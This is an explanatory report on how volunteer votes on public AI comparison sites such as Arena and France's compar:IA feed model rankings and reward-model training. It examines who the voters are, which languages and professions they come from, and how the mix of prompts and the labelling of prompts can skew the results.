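# How volunteer voters shape what AI developers treat as a good answer

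## How public voting on AI answers works

Open evaluation platforms are public websites where anyone can put a question to two AI models at once and vote for the better answer. The best known is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking of models. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta submit models to it, sometimes before release, and use the results to decide what to release and what to improve. The voters are volunteers, usually anonymous and unpaid, and they aren't chosen to represent the public or even the people who use AI.

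### Why there is no answer key

A computer can check the answers to some questions. It can mark a multiple-choice chemistry test against an answer key, or run tests on a piece of software to see whether it passes. Researchers long compared language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly on such questions, partly because these tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat.

Suppose someone asks two models, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. Write her a note about it." One replies with three friendly sentences. The other produces a full page with headings, a firmer tone and a paragraph on local noise rules. Either could be the better answer, depending on the neighbour, how long the barking has gone on and what the person wants the note to achieve, and there is no list of correct notes to mark them against. When Arena launched, its founders gave this difficulty as a reason for building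 it. They said it is very hard to write a program that grades answers to open-ended problems, so evaluators typically have to rely on people. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the site's method, argues that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. It adds that the questions in fixed tests can leak into the text that models learn from, in which case a high score may reflect memory.

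Scores out of ten are hard to compare because one person's seven is another's five. Chiang and colleagues could not hold thousands of strangers to one grading scheme, so they asked each voter only which of two answers was better. That judgment is easier to make but gives less information. Voters don't give a reason, and an answer may win because it was excellent or merely because the other one was worse. Developers now often use AI models as judges in place of people, but they build those judges to approximate human preferences, so human comparison remains the standard.

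### One battle

Arena calls one comparison of two unnamed models a battle. Each battle starts with a text box, which Chiang and colleagues left empty, hoping voters would ask questions they really had. Once the voter enters a prompt, the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side. It draws new and highly ranked models more often, so that their ratings settle sooner and visitors see the models they came for.

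The voter then has four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, "tie", or "both are bad". Anyone who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair and vote later. The conversations that Chiang and colleagues analysed averaged 1.3 turns, a turn being one prompt and its reply, so most votes are based on a single exchange.

The models' names appear after the vote. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the names, which keeps a company's reputation out of the judgment. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to discard conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. The procedure has changed little since. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, which the company updated in November 2026, describes the same steps, with a new pair of models answering the next prompt after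 each vote.

A tie is harder to interpret than a win. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie may only mean that the prompt was easy, not that the two models are equally good. Two models that both correctly name the capital of France will tie, even if one is much better at harder questions.

Arena also offers direct chat, where a visitor picks one model and talks to it. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, so some voters are people who came only to chat. Their votes have counted since 12 May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These battles start mid-conversation and tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Arena found that the votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to. It now adjusts several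 of its rankings for both biases.

### From a vote to a trained model

Each battle produces a record of the prompt, the two answers and the voter's choice. In the barking dog example, the record would contain the request, the three-sentence note, the page with headings, and a vote for, say, the short note. A collection of these records is called preference data.

A reward model is a separate AI model that developers train on preference data to predict choices like that one. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. In the usual formula, the gap between the numbers for answers A and B gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer A:

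P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the short note scores 2 and the long one scores 1, the predicted share of choices for the short note is about 73%. The reward model is useful because it can also score notes that no person has read.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses those scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without it the chatbot can learn to give odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. If the original raters liked short notes, the chatbot ends up writing short notes for everyone, including people who would have picked the long one.

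The same mathematical procedure applies whether the raters are voters, annotators (whom a developer hires and usually instructs in writing), or participants (whom a researcher recruits because of the group they belong to). The resulting chatbots could differ a good deal, though, depending on who the raters were. The number of raters also varies enormously. Chiang and colleagues compared their Arena data with a collection that the AI company Anthropic had released. Anthropic's 338,704 conversations came from 143 people, while Arena's 243,329 came from 90,051.

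### From student project to company

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, after about a week of voting and 4,700 valid votes. The site was then one of several projects of LMSYS, a research collective, and a handful of Berkeley doctoral students and undergraduates did the work. By January 2024 it had around 240,000 votes. It moved to its own web address that September, and LMSYS gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024).

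In April 2025 the team formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and called the site LMArena. In *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, McKay put its traffic at one million visitors a month. In January 2026 Arena took its present name and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By then it was also selling evaluations to AI developers. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive and co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported that the company was claiming tens of millions of monthly visitors (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*).

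All of these counts except McKay's are the company's own, and they don't all measure the same thing. On 22 November 2026, the main ranking for text conversations was based on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models (Arena, 2026). The much larger total includes other kinds of task. When Arena announced 50 million votes in January, it was counting votes on text, images, video, web development and search together.

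Arena had counted a little over 3 million votes by April 2025, so more than nine in ten of the 82 million came after that. The votes that Chiang and colleagues studied in 2024 make up about 0.3% of the June 2026 total. Their description of the voters may still hold, but they wrote it when the site was much smaller and mostly drew people who followed AI closely enough to hear of a student project.

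### What a vote can do

Millions of these votes could together serve as a specification of good behaviour, even though no one asked the voters for one and none of them set out to write it. A specification here means whatever determines the behaviour a model is trained towards, which can be a written document or a body of judgments.

Angelopoulos likens voting on Arena to democracy and calls it "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". The comparison is generous, because an election has a list of eligible voters and gives each of them one ballot, while Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like. People also decide for themselves whether to take part (self-selection), so those who do may differ from those who don't. Voters are also asked a narrow question. The person with the noisy neighbour said which note they liked better, but not how an AI should write to neighbours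 in general or whether it should mention the noise rules to someone who hadn't asked.

Still, Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models. One argument for asking visitors to vote is that the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, whereas a hired rater has to guess. Arena also says that its voters include experts whom labelling firms could not hire, and that they vote out of genuine interest because no one pays them. But Chiang and colleagues were open about offering dozens of leading models for free to encourage people to take part, so some visitors presumably come for the models and vote while using them.

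A vote's importance depends on how it is used. In June 2025, Arena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models, which models they release and which improvements they prioritize. Arena has an obvious interest in saying so, and its claim combines several kinds of influence that each need separate evidence.

The mildest use of votes is to measure models. Each vote feeds into a model's rating, called its Arena score, without changing the model. If the voters' tastes are unusual, the ranking misleads its readers, but no chatbot behaves differently until someone acts on it.

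Developers also send unreleased models to Arena under codenames, sometimes in several versions, and use the votes to help decide which to release. Arena had run more than 300 of these pre-release tests by April 2025. Voters can only choose among versions the developer has already made, so if every version writes long notes, they can't select one that writes short notes.

Votes can influence AI answers through training. Arena returns a share of its data to developers and publishes some of it, including 145,000 battles in the roughly eight months to January 2026. Developers who train a reward model on this data push their AI toward the kinds of answers voters preferred, even in conversations with people who have never heard of Arena. Votes can also shape a model without entering its training data, for example when a team notices that long answers win and writes or buys training examples full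 of them.

Public votes are only one influence on how models answer. Developers also write documents that set out how their models should behave (OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution), and they pay annotators to judge and write answers. Arena itself no longer relies on preference votes alone. Its ranking of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, dates from June 2026 and uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to ask it to try again. A model at the top of the text ranking may therefore answer as it does because of the votes, because the developer's document specified that style, or because annotators happened to share the voters' taste. The ranking looks the same in each case, so only evidence about what developers did with the votes can show which explanation is right.

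## Who votes: numbers, countries, languages and expertise

Arena publishes a good deal about its votes but very little about the people who cast them. Its text battles don't seem to need an account, since they are not on the help page's list of features that do, which includes direct chat and the image and video sections (Arena, 2026). People who sign up give a Google account or an email address and, optionally, a name. Sign-up includes no questions about age, gender, education or work.

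The people whose chats Arena now turns into battles need an account to use direct chat, so Arena could in principle track them across visits. It still wouldn't learn their ages or occupations.

### What the records contain

In August 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, released a log of 1.8 million battles. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the log to study how voters' standards changed. For each battle, the log records the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, some measures of length and difficulty, and a code for the voter. LMSYS derived that code from the voter's network address, which identifies an internet connection rather than a person, so the "users" counted in research on Arena are actually connections. Two students in the same dormitory may share a code, while someone who votes at home, at work and on a phone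 may have three.

The next large release, from 2025, contains less information. It has a code for each session but not for each voter, so Caoui (2025) could not track voters across sessions in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*.

These two releases don't give voters' age, gender, education or occupation, and neither do Arena's 2024 paper and FAQ. According to the FAQ, voters range from AI enthusiasts and students to developers and everyday users, a description that fits almost anyone. In the 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues anticipated that users would mainly be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that this might bias the results, but they had not surveyed anyone. Caoui likewise describes the voters as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, again without survey data. These descriptions are plausible, but the documents don't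 contain the data needed to give an exact share of men or graduates among Arena's voters.

A small Danish project, described in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), ran an online survey in which volunteers could give some personal details before comparing answers in Danish from 18 models. These details suggested that the volunteers skewed towards young, male AI professionals. This is roughly what one would expect, since the team had advertised mostly in channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals. Arena's voters may be different, since some of its visitors come for the free models.

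OpenAI, which estimates the gender of ChatGPT's users from their first names, reported in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that people with typically feminine names had reached about half of usage in 2025 and that their share grew further in early 2026. Many people assume that Arena's voters are mostly men, though Arena has released no data that would let an outsider check. If the assumption is right, Arena's voters differ from the users of the most popular chatbot in at least that respect.

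### How many people are behind the votes

By January 2024, Arena had collected roughly 240,000 votes from about 90,000 network addresses, an average of 2.7 each. In Caoui's sample from the summer of 2024 the average was 2.1, so a typical voter has very little influence.

The number of votes per person varied widely, though. To test a method for spotting suspicious voting, Chiang and colleagues drew 25 ordinary users who had each cast at least 50 votes and compared them with 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" a hundred times. If some addresses accounted for dozens of votes and the average was still below three, a great many others must have voted only once or twice.

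The 2025 data show the same thing within single sessions, in which people could by then keep asking and voting. According to LMArena, as the company was then called, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session ran to 118 votes. When LMArena described the prompts and languages in the data, it counted each session only once so that long sessions would not dominate. For the ranking it counted every vote, so a person who voted 118 times in one session had 118 times the weight of someone who voted once.

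Including these later votes also changed the ranking, lowering the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raising that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Persistent voters might have different tastes, but the earlier answers in the conversation might also explain the change. In a follow-up battle, both models continue from an earlier answer, often written by a different model, and the Gemini models did better when another Gemini model had written it. The published comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

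Most people who try the site don't vote every time. Chiang and colleagues reported over a million visitors by March 2024, and votes had come from around 90,000 addresses by that January. Angelopoulos's totals for June 2026 work out to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some of those conversations took place in direct chat, where there was nothing to vote on. Even so, voters select themselves twice, first by visiting Arena and then by choosing to vote, and they may differ from people who read both answers and leave without voting.

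Some voters do return. Chen and colleagues found 24,508 codes that appeared in the log over at least a month, and used them to study whether voters change. They looked only at votes on pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed, about 1.26 million votes. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who judged both answers bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

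A change in the crowd, such as enthusiasts arriving first and sceptics later, could explain only part of such a rise, because verdicts from the same code also grew harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Even a fixed group of voters would therefore not have kept a fixed standard. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better AI elsewhere. Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend.

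### Languages and countries

Arena's figure of 150 countries doesn't show how many users are in each. The language of the prompts is a better clue to where voters come from, though a rough one, since a programmer in Brazil may well write to Arena in English.

Of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues analysed, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each made up less than 2%. The monthly shares varied widely. English fell from over 80% of prompts in 2023 to about half in 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese was 5–7% in 2023, jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a separate Chinese ranking, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

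Most of the move away from English seems to have happened in the first half of 2024. English already made up just 54% of the battles in Caoui's sample from that summer, and 52.5% in the sample from April to July 2025. In LMArena's own analysis of about the same months, English was also slightly more than half, and the data included over 100 languages.

Little data exists for comparing these shares with those of the world's AI users. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analysed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Over 70% were in English and about 6% in Simplified Chinese, which is close to Arena's figures for the same period. But people who share their conversations are self-selected, as Arena's voters are, and the numbers are now three years old. AI use has since spread, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that user growth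 increasingly comes from outside the United States. The share of English among AI users has therefore probably fallen too, and without newer figures it is hard to say whether Arena's English share, at half, is too high or too low.

The Russian share of 15.7% is almost certainly too high to represent AI users in general, because Russian speakers make up roughly 3% of the world's population. The sudden changes also suggest that the voters are unrepresentative, since the languages of the world's AI users are unlikely to have shifted that much within months. A new ranking or local publicity can bring in many voters at once. Access may also matter, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or mainland China at the time, while Arena let visitors use OpenAI's models and their competitors for free.

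It is less clear how much the change in languages affected the results. The share of English fell sharply in 2024, but Chen and colleagues found no trend that year in how often the stronger of two unchanged models won. They also found the growing harshness in each of the seven most common languages, so it did not come from the newcomers alone. These findings are mildly reassuring, but the win rate is an average over many pairs of models, so a model that writes unusually good Russian could still have gained from the influx without changing it much.

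### France's compar:IA

The French government runs an open evaluation platform, compar:IA, which opened in October 2024 and works much like Arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, counted more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. French accounted for 89.14% of the prompts and English for 8.55%.

The platform has no accounts. Visitors tick a box to agree that others may reuse their data and can then start typing. The team chose this to protect privacy and avoid putting people off, and accepted that it would have no information on voters' age, profession, education or location. It therefore can't compare groups of voters or reweight the votes to match the French population. It is considering optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI.

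compar:IA is informative because its team describes where many of the voters come from. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the team runs workshops in which groups discuss the models' answers. Pix, a French online service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through that course in 2026, about five times as many people as had visited it up to then. One educational service's decision could therefore change who votes more than years of ordinary traffic.

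Termignon and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and self-selected, and they believe voters tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. That fits people who find the site on their own, but in a classroom the teacher chooses the site, and students may vote simply because the lesson calls for it. School use probably brings in people who would never have visited Arena, but it also makes the voters younger and adds a lot of schoolwork to the data.

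The site probably attracts little confidential work, because the team may publish any prompt. A lawyer or a doctor may use compar:IA at home but never ask it questions from work. Their votes would then be weak evidence of what lawyers or doctors want from AI in their jobs.

### Expertise in the language, the subject and AI

Descriptions of Arena's voters as technical or expert can refer to different kinds of knowledge. A native speaker reading the note about the barking dog would notice if its firm tone came across as rude. A housing lawyer would know whether the paragraph on noise rules was correct. Someone who follows AI closely might recognize the headings and extra length as chatbot habits, and be impressed by them or tired of them. A voter can have all of this knowledge or none of it, and Arena doesn't record which.

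Knowledge of the language matters most where models still write badly. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, ran an arena for Basque, a language with about a thousandth as much text on the web as English. It was open to Basque speakers of any level for 14 days. Around 1,680 people made 12,890 judgments, or between seven and eight each on average. Before voting, they had to register their education and how well they knew Basque. Most had a university degree and a high or native level of Basque, and such people also made most of the judgments.

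So even an event open to every speaker drew mainly well-educated ones. The organizers also offered prizes for activity, which brought in more votes but attracted some people who clicked through as many comparisons as possible. The team had to find and ban them. Arena's voters are unpaid, so they at least don't have that motive.

The Basque volunteers judged which answer in each pair had better content and which was in better Basque. If the two verdicts conflicted, they also chose an overall winner. On language, the team's largest model scored 1083, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1082 and close to OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1093. On content, it scored 1127, behind Claude at 1150 and GPT-4o at 1183. A single vote for the better answer would have combined these judgments, and a voter with weak Basque could hardly have judged the language.

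The best evidence on voters' knowledge of the subject comes from Showdown, a ranking that the data company Scale AI launched in September 2025. Its voters are contributors who do annotation work for Scale, rather than members of the public who happen to visit. They get free use of leading models in a chat application, which occasionally prompts them to choose the better of two answers. They can skip the question or opt out altogether. Scale told Bloomberg that the voting is unpaid and that contributors see the free access as a perk.

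Scale AI advertises the ranking as representative because its contributors come from more than 100 countries, speak 70 languages and work in 200 professional domains. This breadth doesn't make the pool representative, because Scale did not recruit contributors to match any population. They had looked for online work with an AI data company and had a résumé to offer, which sets them apart from most users of AI.

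The résumés also make Showdown useful. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort contributors' most recent job titles into 12 professions. They then looked at 583,043 opening prompts from ordinary chats and 108,176 from battles.

The professions used AI for different things. Software engineers asked for help solving a problem in 71% of their prompts, and people in engineering and science did so in 52%. People in law and policy asked for something to be written or edited in 32% of their prompts, more often than others did. Professionals also asked harder questions about their own field. Questions classed as highly difficult made up 61.2% of the medical questions from healthcare workers and 50.7% of the legal questions from lawyers and policy professionals. Healthcare workers sent 11% of all health questions, but 24% of those about surgery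 and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue.

Voters in different professions might prefer different answers only because they ask about different topics, so Gu and colleagues tested whether profession still mattered after allowing for topic. They compared how well two statistical models fitted the votes, one based on the style of the answers and one that also included the voter's profession. If profession made no difference, the test statistic would be around 209. It was 393, and it fell to 305 when topic was taken into account, which is still far more than chance would explain. On this rough measure, topic accounts for about half of the link between profession and preference.

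The test doesn't show how large the differences are, and it may overstate the certainty if a few contributors cast many of the votes. In a comparison of 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models, then new, clearly higher than people in other professions did. Someone choosing a coding assistant for a team of engineers would therefore see different ratings depending on whether they used the engineers' votes or everyone else's. Neither group is wrong, since a person who can't program may care more about a clear explanation than about maintainable code.

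A job title is an imperfect sign of expertise. It doesn't show whether a doctor knows much about the illness in the prompt, or that a patient has read about it for years. It is also a poor guide to knowledge of AI. In Gu and colleagues' data, technology professionals sent 30.4% of questions about technology but only 18.9% of those about building, training and running AI models. Among Scale's contributors, the people most curious about AI often didn't work in software.

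The evidence that Arena's voters are technical is indirect. Caoui found that 21% of English-language battles on Arena were about coding or mathematics, while the share of such conversations on ChatGPT fell from 12% to about 5% between 2024 and 2025. These prompts suggest that many voters have technical interests, but they could come from professional programmers, students with homework or hobbyists who like to give models puzzles.

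Caoui's paper also gives some idea of how much the mix of voters could matter. It uses two samples, totaling 128,850 English-language battles, to estimate how much various features of an answer add to its appeal, and it allows the estimates to vary with the prompt and the voter. Voters differed a good deal in taste, mostly over style (length, readability, tone and formatting). Because their tastes differ, a different group of voters could produce a different average.

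Caoui wanted to measure how much people in general had gained from better models, and estimates that the value of the available chatbots to an average user rose by between 38% and 54% from July 2024 to July 2025. Arena's voters may notice small improvements that other people would miss, so Caoui treats these estimates as upper bounds. The paper also reweights the prompts to match what people ask ChatGPT, with less coding and more everyday advice.

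That adjustment corrects for what Arena's voters ask, but not for who they are. A coding question still counts the same whether a software engineer or a history teacher asked it, and Showdown's results suggest the two would rank the models differently.

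## What volunteers ask the models to do

On open evaluation platforms such as Arena, voters write the prompts as well as judge the answers. This is a second kind of selection, and it can distort a ranking even if the voters are typical users. Someone might ask ChatGPT about a rash, a tax form and a birthday message during the week, then visit Arena to see which model can solve a riddle. If everyone did that, Arena's ranking could mostly measure how well models solve riddles.

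### The mix on Arena

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* breaks down by label the prompts on its redesigned site up to 25 July 2025. A prompt can have several labels or none, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

| Label | What it covers | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Meets at least six of seven criteria for difficulty | 37.33% |
| Coding | Anything involving computer code | 25.78% |
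| Instruction following | Sets specific requirements for the answer | 21.01% |
| Multi-turn | Conversations of more than one turn | 17.76% |
| Long query | Prompts of more than about 375 words | 13.46% |
| Creative writing | Calls for originality or imagination | 11.65% |
| Mathematics | Needs calculation or logical deduction | 6.94% |

Many ordinary requests fit none of these categories. Li, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena Categories* that "write a thank-you email" doesn't count as creative writing, but a request for a humorously sarcastic one would. By that standard, the note about the neighbour's barking dog would probably get no label.

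"Hard" is also a broader category than it sounds. The seven criteria are specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues' examples of hard prompts include a request for a Python module that converts between coordinate systems and a question from someone who wanted to know whether they had saved money by letting a student gym discount lapse for a month.

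*Search Arena* (2025) compares prompts in the site's ordinary text section with those in the section where models can search the web. Programming made up 23% of prompts in the text section and 8% in the search section. Puzzles and step-by-step problems made up 21% and 4%, creative writing 20% and 5%, and requests for current facts 25% and 61%. The two sections may attract different people, but visitors probably also adapt their questions to what they think each section is for.

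### How a prompt gets its label

Arena labels prompts automatically because there are millions of them, too many to sort by hand. Some labels use simple rules. Software detects the language, and a prompt counts as coding if the conversation contains things like blocks of code, commands or the names of programming languages. Labels such as "hard" and "creative writing" need more judgment, so Arena uses a language model to assign them.

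According to Li and colleagues, the team writes a checklist for the category and turns it into instructions for a model. One or more strong models then label a sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles, and the team treats those labels as correct, sometimes after a manual check. Next it looks for a smaller, faster model that reproduces the labels well enough, and uses that model to label the whole collection. The results can be rough. When Arena introduced the creative writing category, the model it chose found 96.6% of the prompts that belonged there, but a third of the prompts it put in the category didn't belong.

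Changing the model that labels prompts can change the apparent mix of prompts. In 2025, LMArena replaced its labelling model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek-V3, and the share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell sharply. LMArena attributed most of the fall to the replacement. It had tested both models against labels from four larger ones, counting a prompt as instruction following if at least two of the four labelled it that way. By this standard, Llama was right about 56.6% of the prompts it labelled as instruction following, compared with 88.6% for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek also missed more, identifying only 69.8% of the instruction-following prompts, compared with 88.6% for Llama.

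These numbers, combined with the accuracy figures that LMArena published, imply that about 18% of the test prompts should have had the label. Llama gave it to about 28% of the prompts, and DeepSeek, the new labeller, gave it to about 14% of the same prompts, half as many.

The replacement probably affected the "hard" category too, in the other direction. The same arithmetic suggests that Llama labelled about 26% of the test prompts hard and DeepSeek about 31%, while the larger models labelled 41% hard. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) had found that about 20% of a million earlier prompts were hard. People may well have started asking harder questions since then, as Arena believes, but some of the rise from 20% to 37% could come from the labelling. The 2025 figure is too imprecise for its decimals to mean much, so "about a third" is a fair summary.

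### Compared with everyday use

OpenAI has a much larger record of what people ask AI, which it studied with academic economists in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages so that no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, made up about 29% of messages. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24% by the end of the period. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

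Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while about 25.8% of Arena prompts involved code, roughly six times the share.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Arena's rules check for code in the answers as well as the prompt, so they may include some conversations that weren't really about programming. But the 23% in *Search Arena*, which comes from a different method, is still more than five times ChatGPT's share. The dates also differ, but correcting for that would probably widen the gap. ChatGPT's whole "technical help" category, which also includes calculation and data analysis, had shrunk to around 5% of messages by July 2025. Even if all of that 5% had been programming, Arena's share in the summer of 2025 would have been about five times as high.

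A difference of this size can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles about coding but only 48% of battles about everything else, with no ties. With Arena's share of coding, A wins 51.1% of all battles. With ChatGPT's share, A wins 48.5%, so B comes out ahead even though no voter has changed their opinion of any answer.

ChatGPT's mix is less clearly the right one to compare with. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and anyone who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. They suggest that technical help may have declined because programmers had moved to specialized tools. They also cite a study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which coding made up 33% of work-related conversations. Arena's 26% is between the ChatGPT and Claude figures, but closer to Claude's.

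OpenAI's newer figures have the same gap. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking still led, while making and analysing images and other media had risen to 7.8% of messages. OpenAI warns that the sample in its *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, probably underrepresents business and technical use because it excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anyone who wants to know which chatbot suits most people's daily questions should still discount Arena's coding votes heavily. For AI use as a whole, including coding agents, Arena's share of coding votes might be about right or too low.

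Coding with an agent, however, differs from pasting code into a chat box. An agent can read a whole project, but Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or around 2,000 English words, when Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the site for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The limit also ruled out most contracts and long reports. Arena now has separate rankings for code and for work with documents, so its text ranking no longer has to cover every kind of task.

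The difference in writing requests may matter as much as the difference in coding requests. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT were to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied, and fiction was the least common of the five kinds of writing. Stories, poems and jokes seem to be much more prominent on Arena. A model that invents entertaining plots but rewrites people's emails in a voice that isn't theirs would do better on Arena than at most people's everyday writing tasks.

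France's compar:IA has a different bias. In Termignon and colleagues' topic table, science and technology account for 17.67% and education for 14.28%. Business and finance follow at 10.10%, while health has 3.20%, home and daily life 2.83%, and food 2.51%. Termignon and colleagues think heavy use in schools may explain the pattern. The site's suggestions can't explain much of it, because visitors use them in fewer than 6% of queries.

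The 32% needs careful interpretation because the counts in the table imply about 820,000 labels for just over 600,000 prompts. Many prompts therefore seem to have more than one label. A question from a physics lesson, for example, could count under both science and education. The published data also exclude about 5% of conversations because an automatic filter detected personal information in them. These probably include some of the most everyday uses of a chatbot.

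Li and colleagues noticed that the share of hard prompts on Arena rises during the school year and suggested homework as a reason. Homework doesn't necessarily make Arena's prompts unrepresentative of how people use chatbots, since tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages.

### Testing the models instead of using them

Some volunteers on Arena ask models to count the r's in "strawberry" because language models were known to get it wrong. In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues studied 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that such questions surged when new models came out. In the week of 8 August, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, versions of the strawberry question were among the most common prompts. Volunteers also often asked whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8.

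Some volunteers asked for almost nothing: variations on "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data. Many visitors also entered the same prompt several times in a day, voting and then starting a new battle with two new models. Dunlap and colleagues found this encouraging because it lets one person judge many models on the same question. Repeating a prompt is a sensible way to test models, but someone who simply needed a recipe would probably stop once they had a good one. They might also try again if they were unhappy with the first two answers.

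Dunlap and colleagues classified about 75% of each day's prompts as unlike any from an earlier day. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted two prompts as duplicates if their lists were similar enough. They chose the similarity cut-off after reading examples, and a stricter or looser one would change the 75% figure.

Singh and colleagues measured the repetition from outside Arena, using 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20.14%, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or about 9% including near-identical wording.

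Repeated prompts affect the ranking less than these figures might suggest, because Arena filters out duplicates before it calculates scores. In an earlier check on battles between Llama 3 and other leading models, LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that about 9% of the prompts were duplicates and that removing them made no significant difference to Llama 3's win rate. But the filter doesn't remove new prompts that voters write only to test the models, such as a riddle or a request for a poem without the letter e.

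The duplication rate is a poor estimate of how many voters are testing the models, because a greeting may be an ordinary way to start a conversation and two people can have the same problem with a spreadsheet. Puzzles are perhaps better evidence of testing. *Search Arena* reports that about a fifth of text prompts seek step-by-step solutions to puzzles and similar problems. Some of those will be homework or work, but probably not all.

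Singh and colleagues suspect that the puzzles come from the many developers among the volunteers. They also repeat another's observation that a released set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. This is weak evidence, since the same may well be true of conversation in general.

### Expert prompts and occupations

In November 2025 Arena added a ranking based only on what it calls expert prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, Arena uses DeepSeek-V3 to check each prompt, without the answers, for the kind of reasoning and framing typical of an expert in the field. About 5.5% of all prompts pass. Most of these are also labelled hard, and those that aren't tend to be advanced questions on non-technical subjects, such as one about the ambiguous radio language that led to a railway incident.

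Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns prompts to 23 occupational fields, which LMArena adapted from the US government's classification of jobs. A prompt can belong to several fields or to none. About 28% of prompts fall under software and IT services, about 25% under writing and language, and about 17% under the sciences. Entertainment and business are each roughly as large as the sciences. LMArena ranks models separately in these five fields and in mathematics, law and government, and medicine. Among expert prompts, software is still the most common field, but mathematics rises to second.

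Rankings change a good deal on expert prompts. In December 2025, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440, a gap of 105 points. When the expert ranking began, the top 30 models in the overall ranking were only about 60 points apart. Models that work through a problem at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9.

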